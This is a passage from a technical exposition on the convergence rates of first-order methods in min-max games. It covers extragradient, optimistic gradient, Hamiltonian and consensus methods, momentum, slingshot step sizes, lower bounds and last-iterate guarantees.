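The method converges if both roots have magnitude below 1 for every λ. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) derives the exact condition for bilinear games with a square, invertible matrix A. OG converges from every starting point if η is below 1/(√3‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. Otherwise, it fails from some starting points. For the game xy, η must be below about 0.577 for OG and below 1 for EG.

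OG's best step size on xy is η = 0.5, at which the squared distance eventually halves at every step, apart from a slowly growing factor. The first step has no earlier gradient to use, so it is a plain gradient step and raises the squared distance to 1.25. The squared distance is still 1.25 after the second step, then falls quickly. After eight gradients, it is 0.16 for OG and 0.44 for EG, which has taken four steps.

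But when the singular values are spread out (κ = L/γ is large), EG converges faster than OG. Zhang and Yu show that OG with its best step size multiplies the distance by about 1 − 1/(6κ²) per step. For EG, the factor above for the squared distance corresponds to 1 − 1/(2κ²) for the distance. EG therefore makes about three times as much progress per step, and about one and a half times as much per gradient, since it computes two gradients per step and OG computes one. OG is slower because it has to use shorter steps.

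Two changes make OG faster on such games. The first is to adjust its weights of 2η on the current gradient and η on the old one. Zhang and Yu give an example on xy in which a relatively larger weight on the old gradient speeds up convergence. The second change, having the players update in turn instead of simultaneously, helps more. It enlarges the range of step sizes that work, and if only one of the two players uses its old gradient, the best convergence factor improves to about 1 − 1/κ².

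Anagnostides and Penna also found that OG converges on bilinear games with a *negative* step size, which moves each player towards a higher loss. This happens because the eigenvalues of a bilinear game come in pairs ±iσ, so reversing the sign of η swaps the two members of each pair and changes only the direction of rotation. The origin is an equilibrium of both xy and −xy. Convergence on bilinear games is therefore no evidence that a method can distinguish a player's minimum from its maximum.

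### Descending the size of the gradient

Games lack the guarantee of progress that a single loss provides, but one can construct a function for all the players to descend together. The obvious candidate is

H(ω) = ½‖v(ω)‖²,

which is zero exactly at the stationary points. Balduzzi and colleagues named it the Hamiltonian, and Hamiltonian gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent on it:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − β∇H(ωₜ), with ∇H = Jᵀv.

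In *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved linear rates for this method. Their core argument starts with a step with β = 1/M, where M is the Lipschitz constant of ∇H. This step lowers H by at least ‖Jᵀv‖²/(2M), as in any smooth minimisation. If the singular values of J are at least γ, then ‖Jᵀv‖² is at least γ²‖v‖² = 2γ²H, so each step multiplies H by at most 1 − γ²/M.

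This does not depend on monotonicity, so Abernethy and colleagues could cover min-max problems in which neither player's loss is linear or strongly convex, provided the coupling between the players is strong enough compared with their own curvatures. An example is g(x) + 3c x·y − h(y), where g and h are any convex functions whose gradients have Lipschitz constant c.

Automatic differentiation can compute the product Jᵀv directly, without forming the matrix J, so the computation required is moderate. Abernethy and colleagues count this as two gradient evaluations, and *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (2020) describes the time it takes as comparable to that of a gradient. Each player also needs access to the other players' losses, because its part of Jᵀv contains derivatives of their gradients, whereas in EG and OG each player needs only the gradient of its own loss.

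Rotation does not prevent Hamiltonian descent from converging. On xy, Jᵀv equals (x, y), and one step with β = 1 reaches the equilibrium exactly. But the method makes ordinary minimisation slower. If a single quadratic loss has curvatures between μ and L, then H has curvatures between μ² and L², so the number of steps rises from order L/μ to order (L/μ)².

A more serious drawback is that H does not distinguish between kinds of stationary points. In the earlier game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²), H is 2x² + 2y², so Hamiltonian descent leads to the origin, which is not a Nash equilibrium. The method can also stop at a point that isn't stationary. A single player with loss x³/3 + x has gradient x² + 1, which is never zero, but H = ½(x² + 1)² has its minimum at x = 0. Descent on H stops there, although the player could lower its loss by reducing x. This second failure occurs only where J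 is singular, which the condition γ > 0 rules out. Abernethy and colleagues rule out the first by assuming that every stationary point is a solution of the min-max problem.

Mescheder and colleagues had earlier combined the two directions in a method they designed for GANs, consensus optimisation:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − αv(ωₜ) − β∇H(ωₜ).

*Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, explains that the name refers to how the H term encourages the players to agree. The v term makes each player lower its own loss, and the H term damps the rotation.

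Combining them reduces the risk of stopping at unwanted points but doesn't remove it. Suppose a player is at a maximum of its loss, where the curvature is −c. One step of consensus optimisation multiplies a small displacement by 1 + αc − βc². If βc is less than α, the player moves away, as it should. If βc is larger, the H term outweighs the gradient term and, for small enough steps, the maximum attracts the player. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* lists these spurious attractors as a drawback of the method. At the same maximum, EG multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc + η²c², which is always above 1, so the player moves away.

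On bilinear games, however, EG and consensus optimisation are the same method. There v is linear, so the gradient at the trial point is v − ηJv, and since J is antisymmetric, −Jv equals Jᵀv. The EG update is therefore

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηv − η²Jᵀv,

which is consensus optimisation with α = η and β = η². In a purely bilinear game, EG's second gradient provides the H term without any second derivatives. Once the players have curvature of their own, −Jv and Jᵀv differ, and so do the methods.

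This connection explains a result of Zhang and Yu, who allowed EG to use different step sizes for the trial and the actual update. They found the best rate on bilinear games when the trial step is extremely long and the actual step extremely short. The H term depends only on the product of the two step sizes, so it remains in this limit while the v term vanishes, and EG becomes Hamiltonian descent. The distance then shrinks by a factor of (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1) per step, or about 1 − 2/κ², which is four times as fast as EG with equal steps. In an experiment with a small Wasserstein GAN that learns the mean of a Gaussian distribution, a trial step of 2 with an actual step of 0.02 converged better than 0.2 for both. The theory assumes that v is linear, however, and in a strongly curved game a very long trial step may land where the gradient has little to do with the players' current position.

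### One rate from bilinear to strongly monotone games

In 1995, Paul Tseng proved linear rates for EG on both bilinear games and strongly monotone games. Later work on EG and OG mostly treated the two cases separately. Analyses of the purely bilinear case no longer applied once the game had even a little curvature, and those based on strong monotonicity gave almost no guarantee when μ was small. Azizian and colleagues proved a single bound that covers both cases and everything between them.

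Suppose v is L-Lipschitz and strongly monotone with constant μ, where μ may be zero, and the singular values of J are at least γ > 0 everywhere. Then EG with η = 1/(4L) multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most

1 − ¼(μ/L + γ²/(16L²))

at every step, from any starting point.

The proof rests on an identity. Let ω be the current point, u the trial point and ω⁺ the next point. Expanding the square and using ω − u = ηv(ω) gives

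‖ω⁺ − ω*‖² = ‖ω − ω*‖² − 2ηv(u)·(u − ω*) − η²‖v(ω)‖² + η²‖v(u) − v(ω)‖².

The third term is crucial. In the corresponding expansion for the plain gradient method, the same term has a plus sign and causes the outward drift. With EG, a large gradient brings the players closer to the equilibrium.

The last term arises because the method uses a trial point instead of the point where the step lands. By the Lipschitz condition, v changes by at most ηL‖v(ω)‖ between ω and u. At η = 1/(4L), this bound is a quarter of ‖v(ω)‖, so the last term cancels at most a sixteenth of the third.

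The second term contains the attraction. Strong monotonicity makes it at least as favourable as −2ημ‖u − ω*‖², but this involves the distance from the trial point, and the bound needs the distance from ω. Since ‖u − ω*‖² is at least ½‖ω − ω*‖² − ‖u − ω‖², one can make the exchange by giving up at most another half of the third term. What remains is

‖ω⁺ − ω*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖ω − ω*‖² − (7/16)η²‖v(ω)‖².

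Finally, ‖v(ω)‖ is at least γ‖ω − ω*‖. Substituting this and η = 1/(4L), and rounding 7/16 down to 1/4, gives the stated rate.

The two terms of the rate correspond to two ways of reaching the equilibrium. The term μ/L measures how strongly the players' own curvature pulls them toward it. The term γ²/L² measures how well the trial step turns the rest of the gradient, including rotation, into inward motion. Its factors are squared because this effect is of second order in η. Because the bound adds the two terms, the players benefit from whichever is larger. The second dominates when γ² exceeds 16μL, as it does in games with strong, even coupling and little curvature. When minimising a single convex loss, γ may be no larger than μ, and EG then has no significant advantage over gradient descent to justify computing a second gradient.

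Azizian and colleagues prove corresponding results for OG and consensus optimisation under the same conditions, except that consensus optimisation requires a bound M on the Lipschitz constant of ∇H instead of L.

| Method | Guaranteed relative reduction per step | Error measured | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EG | ¼(μ/L + γ²/(16L²)) | Squared distance | Two gradients |
| OG | ¼(μ/L + γ²/(32L²)) | Squared distance, up to an initial factor of 2 | One gradient |
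| Consensus optimisation | μ²/(2M) + γ²/(4M) | H | One gradient and one product Jᵀv |

With OG, the squared distance can rise in a single step, as it does at the start on xy, so the proof tracks the squared distance plus a multiple of the squared length of the last move, a sum that shrinks steadily. Per gradient, OG's guarantee is twice as good as EG's when μ/L dominates and equal to it when μ is zero. These are only bounds, though, and the exact factors are slightly better for EG on bilinear games with widely spread singular values.

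The consensus rate depends on μ², so it is weaker than the others in games where convergence comes mainly from curvature. The paper's theorem gives a second term of at least γ²/(2M), but the proof supports only γ²/(4M). The advantage of this rate over the earlier result of Abernethy and colleagues, who treated consensus optimisation as a small perturbation of Hamiltonian descent, is that it uses strong monotonicity.

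### The nearly bilinear game again

The game f(x, y) = (ε/2)(x² − y²) + xy shows how much the second term can matter. When ε = 0.01, μ is 0.01, while L and γ are both very close to 1. A bound based on μ alone guarantees only that each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − ε/4, so cutting the distance a thousandfold could take about 5,500 steps. The unified bound guarantees the same reduction in about 755.

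The true figure is lower still. With η = 0.25 and λ = 0.01 ± i, the EG factor 1 − ηλ + η²λ² is about 0.935 ∓ 0.249i, and its squared magnitude is 0.936. Reducing the distance to the equilibrium a thousandfold therefore takes about 209 steps of two gradients each, or 418 gradients. The plain gradient method needs some 138,000 gradients at its best step size. OG with the same η needs about 184 steps of one gradient each.

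Making the game more nearly bilinear hardly changes how many steps EG needs. It needs about 227 at ε = 0.001, and the number approaches about 229 as ε goes to zero. But with alternating gradient steps, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The step size η = 0.25 follows the theorem and is cautious for this game. With η = 0.7, EG needs only 44 steps. Both eigenvalues have the same magnitude here, so one step size can suit both, which is rarely possible in a larger game.

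Near the solution, Azizian and colleagues have a sharper bound that replaces the global constants with the eigenvalues of J. With η = 1/(4 max|λ|), the spectral radius of the EG update satisfies

ρ² ≤ 1 − ¼(min Re λ / max|λ| + min|λ|² / (16 max|λ|²)).

The difference is largest when the players have unequal curvature. In the game xy + x²/2, only the first player's loss is curved, so μ is zero. The singular values of J are about 0.62 and 1.62, and the global bound guarantees that the distance to equilibrium falls by a factor of 1,000 only after about 6,050 steps. Because rotation spreads the curvature across both eigenvalues, each has real part ½ and magnitude 1, and the local bound implies about 91 steps. The actual number at η = 0.25 is about 46.

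All of these linear rates require either μ or γ to be positive. In many convex-concave problems neither is positive, since some directions may have no curvature and no coupling near the solution. The general guarantees for such problems are sublinear.

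## What is the fastest rate a first-order method can achieve?

On a bilinear game, the number of steps that EG and OG need grows as the square of κ = σmax/σmin, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the coupling matrix. To find out whether another method could do better, we need a lower bound, which is a proof that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain number of steps on some game in a class. Games with a linear v are hard enough for such a proof.

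### Methods as polynomials

Suppose v(ω) = J(ω − ω*) with a constant matrix J, as in any quadratic game. A first-order method moves only along combinations of the gradients it has already computed. The first gradient is J times the initial error, and each new gradient multiplies a combination of earlier errors by J once more. After t gradients the error is therefore

ωₜ − ω* = pₜ(J)(ω₀ − ω*),

where pₜ is a polynomial of degree at most t with pₜ(0) = 1. For the plain gradient method, pₜ(λ) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. For EG it is (1 − ηλ + η²λ²)ˢ after s steps, which take 2s gradients.

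Each mode with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by pₜ(λ), so a fast method needs a polynomial that equals 1 at zero and is small at every eigenvalue of J. If some eigenvalues are close to zero and others are far away, the polynomial must drop steeply near zero and then stay small over a long range, which requires a high degree. *Accelerating Smooth Games by Manipulating Spectral Shapes* (Azizian, Scieur and colleagues, 2020) turns the search for the best rate into the geometric problem of finding how small such a polynomial can be over a whole region where the eigenvalues may lie.

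If the region is a real segment from μ to L, as for a single quadratic loss, the best choices have been known for decades. They are rescaled Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate between equal bounds along the segment. In the long run, they shrink the error by a factor of (√L − √μ)/(√L + √μ) per gradient. They therefore need on the order of √(L/μ) steps, whereas gradient descent needs on the order of L/μ. This improvement is called acceleration.

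Acceleration is impossible on a disc with centre c > 0 and radius r < c. If a polynomial of degree t has absolute value at most M on the disc, then its absolute value at any point λ outside the disc is at most M(|λ − c|/r)ᵗ. A first-order method's polynomial must equal 1 at zero, which lies at distance c from the centre, so M is at least (r/c)ᵗ. The plain gradient method with step size 1/c achieves this bound.

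In a strongly monotone game, the eigenvalues can lie anywhere with real part at least μ and absolute value at most L. That region contains a disc with centre (L + μ)/2 and radius (L − μ)/2, so no first-order method can guarantee a factor below (L − μ)/(L + μ) per gradient. If L/μ is 100, reducing the error a thousandfold takes at least 346 gradients in the worst case, whereas 38 are enough for a single quadratic loss with the same constants. EG matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, needing order L/μ steps, so acceleration is impossible for strongly monotone games in general. A faster method has to use more specific information about where the eigenvalues lie.

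### More gradients per step, or more memory

One might hope to improve on EG by extrapolating further before each update. In their unified analysis of EG, Azizian and colleagues considered every method that computes the next point from the current one alone, using k gradients and any fixed step sizes. One step of such a method multiplies each mode by a fixed polynomial of degree at most k, and repeating the step only raises this polynomial to a power. For k ≥ 6, which also covers methods with fewer gradients per step, there is a bilinear game on which

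ρ ≥ 1 − (k³/2π)(γ²/L²).

There is also a convex minimisation problem on which ρ ≥ 1 − (4k³/π)(μ/L). Both problems need enough parameters for the given k.

The same ratios, γ²/L² and μ/L, appear in EG's rate. With a fixed number of gradients per step, further extrapolation can therefore gain only a constant factor, however badly conditioned the game is. But the factor k³ makes the bound loose for large k, so it does not rule out a larger gain from methods whose cycle of steps grows longer as the game becomes harder.

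The alternative is to remember earlier iterates. Ibrahim, Azizian and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Lower Bounds and Conditioning of Differentiable Games*, studied methods that combine the last p iterates according to a fixed rule, without extrapolation. If such a method converges on a quadratic game, then

ρ ≥ 1 − 2/(q^(1/p) + 1),

where q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute value among the eigenvalues of J. Without momentum, p is 1 and the number of steps is at least of order q. With momentum, p is 2 and the bound falls to order √q. This bound applies to every quadratic game on which the method converges, even one in which the players do not affect each other at all. It therefore cannot reflect the extra difficulty that rotation causes.

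Ibrahim and colleagues obtained a more informative bound for min-max problems by constructing a hard one. It has infinitely many variables, arranged so that each is coupled only to its neighbours. If the players start at zero, each step can move only one more variable in each player's row away from zero, like a row of falling dominoes. But the solution is non-zero all along the row, so the variables that have not yet moved put a floor under the error. For bilinear games, the distance after t steps is at least

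(1 − 2/(κ + 1))ᵗ⁺¹

times the initial distance, even if each step uses two gradients as EG does.

The first version of this argument measured difficulty by the ratio of the coupling strength to the players' own curvatures. A bilinear game has no curvature, so this ratio is infinite, even though EG converges linearly on such a game. The refined version also accounts for the weakest coupling, σmin, which makes κ finite. The number of steps must then grow at least in proportion to κ. EG and OG need order κ² steps, which left a gap between the lower bound and the rates of known methods.

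### Momentum and the shape of the spectrum

Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous move to each step:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − αv(ωₜ) + β(ωₜ − ωₜ₋₁).

Momentum with a positive β is the classical way to accelerate gradient descent on a single loss, but on a bilinear game it does not stop the players from spiralling outwards. Gidel and colleagues found that a negative β, combined with alternating updates, does make them converge, but this takes on the order of κ² steps. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (2026) settled two questions that had been open for years by showing that negative momentum can converge on convex-concave problems in general and can speed up convergence where GDA already converges.

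Azizian and colleagues reached order κ with positive momentum by changing the vector field first. They replaced v(ω) with

(v(ω − ηv(ω)) − v(ω))/η,

the scaled difference between the gradient at a trial point and the current gradient. In a bilinear game this equals −J²(ω − ω*). The eigenvalues of J are ±iσ, so those of −J² are σ², which are real and positive. The rotation has gone, but the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is now κ². Momentum takes the square root of that ratio, which brings it back to κ. With √α = 2/(σmax + σmin) and √β = (σmax − σmin)/(σmax + σmin), the distance shrinks in the long run by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, or the square root of this per gradient.

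No first-order method has a better long-run rate on bilinear games. The eigenvalues come in pairs ±iσ, so replacing p(λ) with the average of p(λ) and p(−λ) never makes the worst case worse. We can therefore assume that p has only even powers, so it is a polynomial in λ² of half the degree. This reduces the problem to the familiar one on the real segment from σmin² to σmax², with half as many steps.

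But the method works only because each player's objective has no curvature in that player's own variables. Shugart and Altschuler point out that on f = x² the method moves x uphill and diverges exponentially, because −J² is negative.

Adding momentum to EG itself gives a more versatile method, momentum extragradient:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − αv(ωₜ − ηv(ωₜ)) + β(ωₜ − ωₜ₋₁).

*When is Momentum Extragradient Optimal?* (Kim, Gidel and colleagues, 2024) identifies which spectra suit the method. The trial step turns each eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − ηλ), and momentum then works best if the results are real and positive. For λ = a + ib, the imaginary part of λ(1 − ηλ) is b(1 − 2ηa), which is zero only if b = 0 or a = 1/(2η). The ideal eigenvalues therefore lie on the real axis, on the vertical line a = 1/(2η), or on both.

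| Eigenvalues of J | Kind of problem | Trial step η | Approximate reduction per gradient when badly conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, in two intervals of equal length, from μ₁ to L₁ and from μ₂ to L₂ | Minimisation with two clusters of curvatures | 1/(μ₁ + L₂) | 2√(μ₁/L₂)/√(1 − R²) |
| A cross: real from μ to L, plus a vertical bar of half-height c through the midpoint | Game with both real and complex modes | 1/(μ + L) | 2√(μ/L)/√(1 + 4c²/L²) |
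| s ± iσ, with σ from σmin to σmax | Bilinear game plus equal curvature s in every direction | 1/(2s) | √((s² + σmin²)/(s² + σmax²)) |

Here R is the gap between the two intervals divided by the distance from μ₁ to L₂. With two clusters, the method converges faster than the classical limit for a single segment because it also uses the fact that no eigenvalue lies in the gap.

The cross is the clearest example of how much the shape affects the rate. With μ = 0.01, L = 1 and c = 0.495, the cross fits inside the disc on which the plain gradient method is optimal, and that method multiplies the error by 0.980 per gradient. Momentum extragradient multiplies it by 0.867 per gradient in the long run, so each further thousandfold reduction takes about 49 gradients instead of 346. Kim and colleagues suggest that a cross may resemble the spectra of some GANs more closely than the purely imaginary spectrum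 of a bilinear game does.

The nearly bilinear game (ε/2)(x² − y²) + xy is an extreme example of the third shape, since its only eigenvalues are ε ± i. The optimal momentum is then zero, and the method is EG with a trial step of 1/(2ε) and an actual step of 2ε/(1 + ε²). These steps make the EG factor exactly zero, so the players reach the equilibrium in one step. With equal steps of 0.25 and ε = 0.01, EG took about 209 steps to come a thousand times closer to the equilibrium. One-step convergence is possible only because a quadratic polynomial can vanish at both eigenvalues. No polynomial of low degree can vanish at thousands of different eigenvalues.

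For most games the eigenvalues will fit these shapes only roughly. Azizian and colleagues examined how much deviation from the real segment between μ and L plain momentum can handle by widening the segment into an ellipse. Momentum still accelerates convergence until the imaginary parts reach about √(μL), which is 0.1 if μ = 0.01 and L = 1. Beyond that the advantage shrinks, and it is gone when the ellipse becomes a disc.

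This also explains the step sizes that momentum extragradient needs on a purely bilinear game. The trial step turns ±iσ into ησ² ± iσ, whose real parts run from ησmin² to ησmax². The imaginary parts reach σmax and must stay below the limit of ησminσmax, so η must be at least about 1/σmin. The actual step must then be of order σmin/σmax², smaller than the trial step by a factor of order κ². The method achieves order κ only if both steps are tuned precisely.

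Azizian and colleagues considered two methods that need less information. Anderson acceleration, which computes a good combination of past iterates as it runs, can adapt to an unknown spectrum, but a similar lower bound still applies while there are fewer steps than parameters. Consensus optimisation with momentum needs on the order of L/γ steps near a solution, for both bilinear and strongly monotone games. The first-order bound does not apply to it because it uses the products Jᵀv, which contain second derivatives.

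### Slingshot step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler found that GDA can reach the optimal rate on bilinear games without momentum or extrapolation, if some of its step sizes are negative. Let the coupling matrix be B, so that f = xᵀBy. In the first step of each pair, the x player takes a normal step of size h, while the y player takes a step of size h in the wrong direction:

x₁ = x₀ − hBy₀, y₁ = y₀ − hBᵀx₀.

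In the second step they exchange roles:

x₂ = x₁ + hBy₁, y₂ = y₁ + hBᵀx₁.

Each step is a matrix acting on (x, y). The first has rows (I, −hB) and (−hBᵀ, I), and the second has rows (I, hB) and (hBᵀ, I). When we multiply them, the terms of first order in h cancel and leave

x₂ = (I − h²BBᵀ)x₀, y₂ = (I − h²BᵀB)y₀.

The players no longer affect each other, and for small enough h both move towards the equilibrium. On xy with h = 0.5, they go from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, 0). The first step takes them further from the equilibrium, but the second brings them closer than where they started. Shugart and Altschuler call these slingshot step sizes. A pair of slingshot steps is equivalent to one step of Hamiltonian descent with step size h², although the players compute only ordinary gradients.

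The players' step sizes must sometimes be negative, must sometimes differ from each other, and must change over time. A step with sizes α and β on xy multiplies areas by 1 + αβ, so the players can converge only if α and β sometimes have opposite signs, and are therefore sometimes unequal. If they had opposite signs but never changed, the update matrix would have eigenvalues 1 ± √(−αβ), one of which is above 1, and the players would diverge along the corresponding direction. Swapping α and β after each step prevents this, because the direction that grows in one step shrinks in the next.

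It remains to choose h. With the best constant value, h = √(2/(σmax² + σmin²)), each pair shrinks the distance by a factor of (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1), so the number of steps is still of order κ². To reach order κ, h must also vary from pair to pair. A pair with step size h eliminates any mode with σ = 1/h completely, so a sequence of T pairs can eliminate T chosen values of σ. The best values of σ² are the roots of the Chebyshev polynomial on the segment from σmin² to σmax²:

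rⱼ = (σmax² + σmin²)/2 + ((σmax² − σmin²)/2) cos((2j + 1)π/(2T)), for j = 0, …, T − 1,

with hⱼ = 1/√rⱼ. After T pairs, the distance is at most 2qᵀ/(1 + q²ᵀ) times its initial value, where q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Shugart and Altschuler prove that no first-order method can guarantee less after 2T gradients, even if it treats x and y differently.

For singular values from 0.1 to 1, κ is 10 and q is 9/11. Cutting the players' distance to the solution by a factor of 1,000 takes the following work in the worst case.

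| Method | Steps | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EG, η = 0.9 | 1,713 | 3,426 |
| EG with its best single step size, η = 0.995 | 1,403 | 2,806 |
| Slingshot GDA, constant h = 1.41 | 692 | 692 |
| Slingshot GDA, optimal schedule | 76 | 76 |

With 74 gradients, no first-order method could guarantee the same reduction.

The optimal schedule is delicate, however. Its values of h range from 1.0 to 9.8. The pair with the largest h shrinks the mode with σ = 0.1 by 96% but makes the mode with σ = 1 about 95 times larger, and the other pairs must reverse this growth. The order of the pairs matters only because of rounding errors, and Shugart and Altschuler recommend an order that limits the intermediate growth. They also expect the method to be more sensitive to inexact gradients. Finally, the schedule requires bounds on the singular values and a total number of steps chosen in advance.

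Equal forward and backward steps can fail when v is not linear. Suppose f depends only on x and equals x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − ½ beyond that. Well outside this interval the slope is constant, so a forward step followed by an equal backward step returns x to where it started. For general convex-concave problems, Shugart and Altschuler therefore changed the schedule so that the players move forward on average. A coin toss decides which player first steps backwards while the other steps forwards. Then only the player who stepped backwards moves again, this time forwards. To second order in h, the expected result is a step of consensus optimisation, with weight h/2 on v and h²/2 on Jᵀv.

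In strongly convex-strongly concave problems with h = 1/(3L), each pair multiplies the expected squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − μ/(3L). The method therefore needs on the order of L/μ steps from any starting point, as EG does. Without strong convexity and concavity there is no linear rate, but if h is below 1/(3L), the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over the run, falls as 1/t.

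### Min-max problems and variational inequalities

Most methods for min-max problems treat them as variational inequalities, using v without distinguishing which parameters belong to which player. EG, OG and the momentum methods do this when both players use the same step sizes. Slingshot GDA does not, because it reverses the sign of one player's step. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities*, proved that this gives it a convergence rate on quadratic problems that no variational inequality method can match.

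A method that follows only v produces a polynomial in J, whose eigenvalues can lie anywhere in the region with real part at least μ and absolute value at most L. If the players take steps of equal size and opposite sign, they both follow the gradient of f, and the result is a polynomial in the Hessian of f. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real, and they lie between −L and −μ or between μ and L. When μ is zero, the region for J is a half-disc of radius L, while the region for the Hessian is the segment from −L to L. The half-disc contains this segment rotated by 90 degrees onto the imaginary axis, as well as other points, so a polynomial can be smaller on the segment than on the half-disc.

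Shugart and Altschuler compared slingshot GDA with methods that follow only v on strongly convex-strongly concave quadratic problems with large L/μ. Slingshot GDA reduces the distance after T steps to about exp(−Tμ/L) times its initial value. For any method that follows only v, the worst-case factor is at least about exp(−0.77Tμ/L) (0.77 is 4/(3√3), rounded), so it needs about 1.3 times as many steps in the long run. If L/μ is 100, slingshot GDA guarantees a thousandfold reduction in 762 steps, and no method that follows only v can guarantee it in fewer than 889. The simpler argument with a disc gave a minimum of only 346.

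The advantage disappears for a purely bilinear game, because the eigenvalues ±iσ of J are those of the Hessian rotated by 90 degrees. In that case, momentum on the transformed vector field has the same asymptotic rate as slingshot GDA. The advantage appears when the players' objectives can also have curvature in their own variables, since J can then have eigenvalues throughout the half-disc. This shortcut is unavailable for a general variational inequality, which has no separate x and y whose signs could be reversed.

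The proof covers only quadratic problems, and in practice a poorly chosen step size could easily erase a factor of 1.3. The gap is larger in quadratic convex-concave problems with μ = 0, where neither kind of method has a linear rate. After T steps, Slingshot GDA reduces the gradient norm to about L/T times the initial distance, while a method that follows only v can guarantee no better than about 2.6L/T times that distance.

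## How fast is convergence in general convex-concave games?

A general convex-concave game may have neither the curvature nor the coupling that linear rates require. For example, in the game f(x, y) = σxy, σ can be arbitrarily small. One EG step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴, which approaches 1 as σ goes to zero. However many steps EG takes, it makes almost no progress if σ is small enough, so no bound on the distance that shrinks with the number of steps can hold for all these games.

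The norm of the game vector field behaves better, because here it is σ times the distance. When σ is tiny the players approach the equilibrium slowly, but they also have little to gain by getting there. If they start at distance R, then after t steps

‖v(ωₜ)‖² = σ²R²(1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴)ᵗ.

For a given t, ‖v‖² is largest when σ is about 1/(η√t). The players converge faster when σ is larger, and the gradient is small from the start when σ is smaller. At the worst σ, ‖v‖² is about R²/(eη²t), so EG's guarantee for this measure is sublinear.

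### Converting between error measures

As shown earlier, a small ‖v‖ implies a small duality gap in a convex-concave problem. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis extend this to monotone games with K players in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*. If each player can deviate within a region of diameter at most Δ, the players' total possible gain from deviating individually is at most Δ√K‖v‖. In a two-player min-max problem, this total is the duality gap.

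There is also a bound in the other direction. If one player takes a gradient step of size 1/L while the other stands still, its loss falls by at least the squared norm of its gradient divided by 2L. The gap counts the best possible deviations, so it is at least as large as the sum of these two gains. As long as the steps stay inside the region,

‖v‖²/(2L) ≤ gap ≤ √2 Δ‖v‖.

Neither exponent of ‖v‖ can be improved, because the gap is exactly ‖v‖²/2 for f = (x² − y²)/2 and proportional to ‖v‖ for f = xy. A 1/T rate for ‖v‖² therefore guarantees only a 1/√T rate for the gap, and guaranteeing a 1/T rate for the gap would require ‖v‖² to fall as 1/T². A 1/T rate for the gap does guarantee a 1/T rate for ‖v‖².

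The following table gives the guaranteed rates after T steps, without their constants. Anchored methods add a shrinking pull towards the starting point.

| Method | Output | Duality gap | ‖v‖² | New gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG | Averaged iterate | 1/T | 1/T | Two |
| EG | Last iterate | 1/√T | 1/T | Two |
| OG | Last iterate | 1/√T | 1/T | One |
| Anchored GDA | Last iterate | 1/√T | 1/T | One |
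| Anchored EG | Last iterate | 1/T | 1/T² | Two |
| Anchored OG | Last iterate | 1/T | 1/T² | One |
| Best possible order for first-order methods | Any | 1/T | 1/T² | – |

Arkadi Nemirovski proved the gap rate for averaged EG on bounded domains in 2004. *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Yoon and Ryu, 2021) reports that, by lower bounds from the same line of work, no first-order method can improve the order of this rate. The ‖v‖² rate in that row follows from the conversion above.

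The relevant column depends on the game. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (Sohrabi, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends the gap for games with naturally bounded strategies, such as probabilities over a list of actions. It uses ‖v‖² for neural networks, whose parameters are unbounded.

### The last iterate of EG and OG

The identity behind EG's linear rate still tells us something when μ and γ are zero. It becomes

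‖ωₜ₊₁ − ω*‖² ≤ ‖ωₜ − ω*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖v(ωₜ)‖².

When we sum this inequality over T steps, all the distances cancel except the first and last, so at least one of the points visited satisfies ‖v‖² ≤ R²/(η²(1 − η²L²)T). The step size η = 1/(√2 L) minimizes this bound, giving 4L²R²/T. But the bound applies only to the best iterate, so the players might reach a good point and then move away from it.

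To cover the last iterate, one has to show that ‖v‖ does not grow much afterwards. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) showed this for EG in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, also assuming that the game Jacobian is Lipschitz with constant Λ. Their step size can be at most 5/(ΛR), so the guarantee weakens as Λ grows. In *Extragradient Method*, Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021) proved the 1/T rate for ‖v‖² using only monotonicity and the Lipschitz constant L, which showed that the Jacobian assumption was not necessary, as Golowich and colleagues had suspected it was.

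For OG the same question stayed open a little longer. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, answered it with the help of a computer. They treated the worst possible game as an unknown and looked for the one that leaves ‖v(ω_T)‖² as large as possible. A run of T steps visits only finitely many points, so they could replace the game by the values of v at those points and require each pair of values to satisfy the monotonicity and Lipschitz inequalities. This gives a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves. Its solutions for several values of T pointed to a 1/T rate and guided the search for a proof. With η = 1/(3L), the result is

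‖v(ω_T)‖² ≤ 123L²R²/(T + 32).

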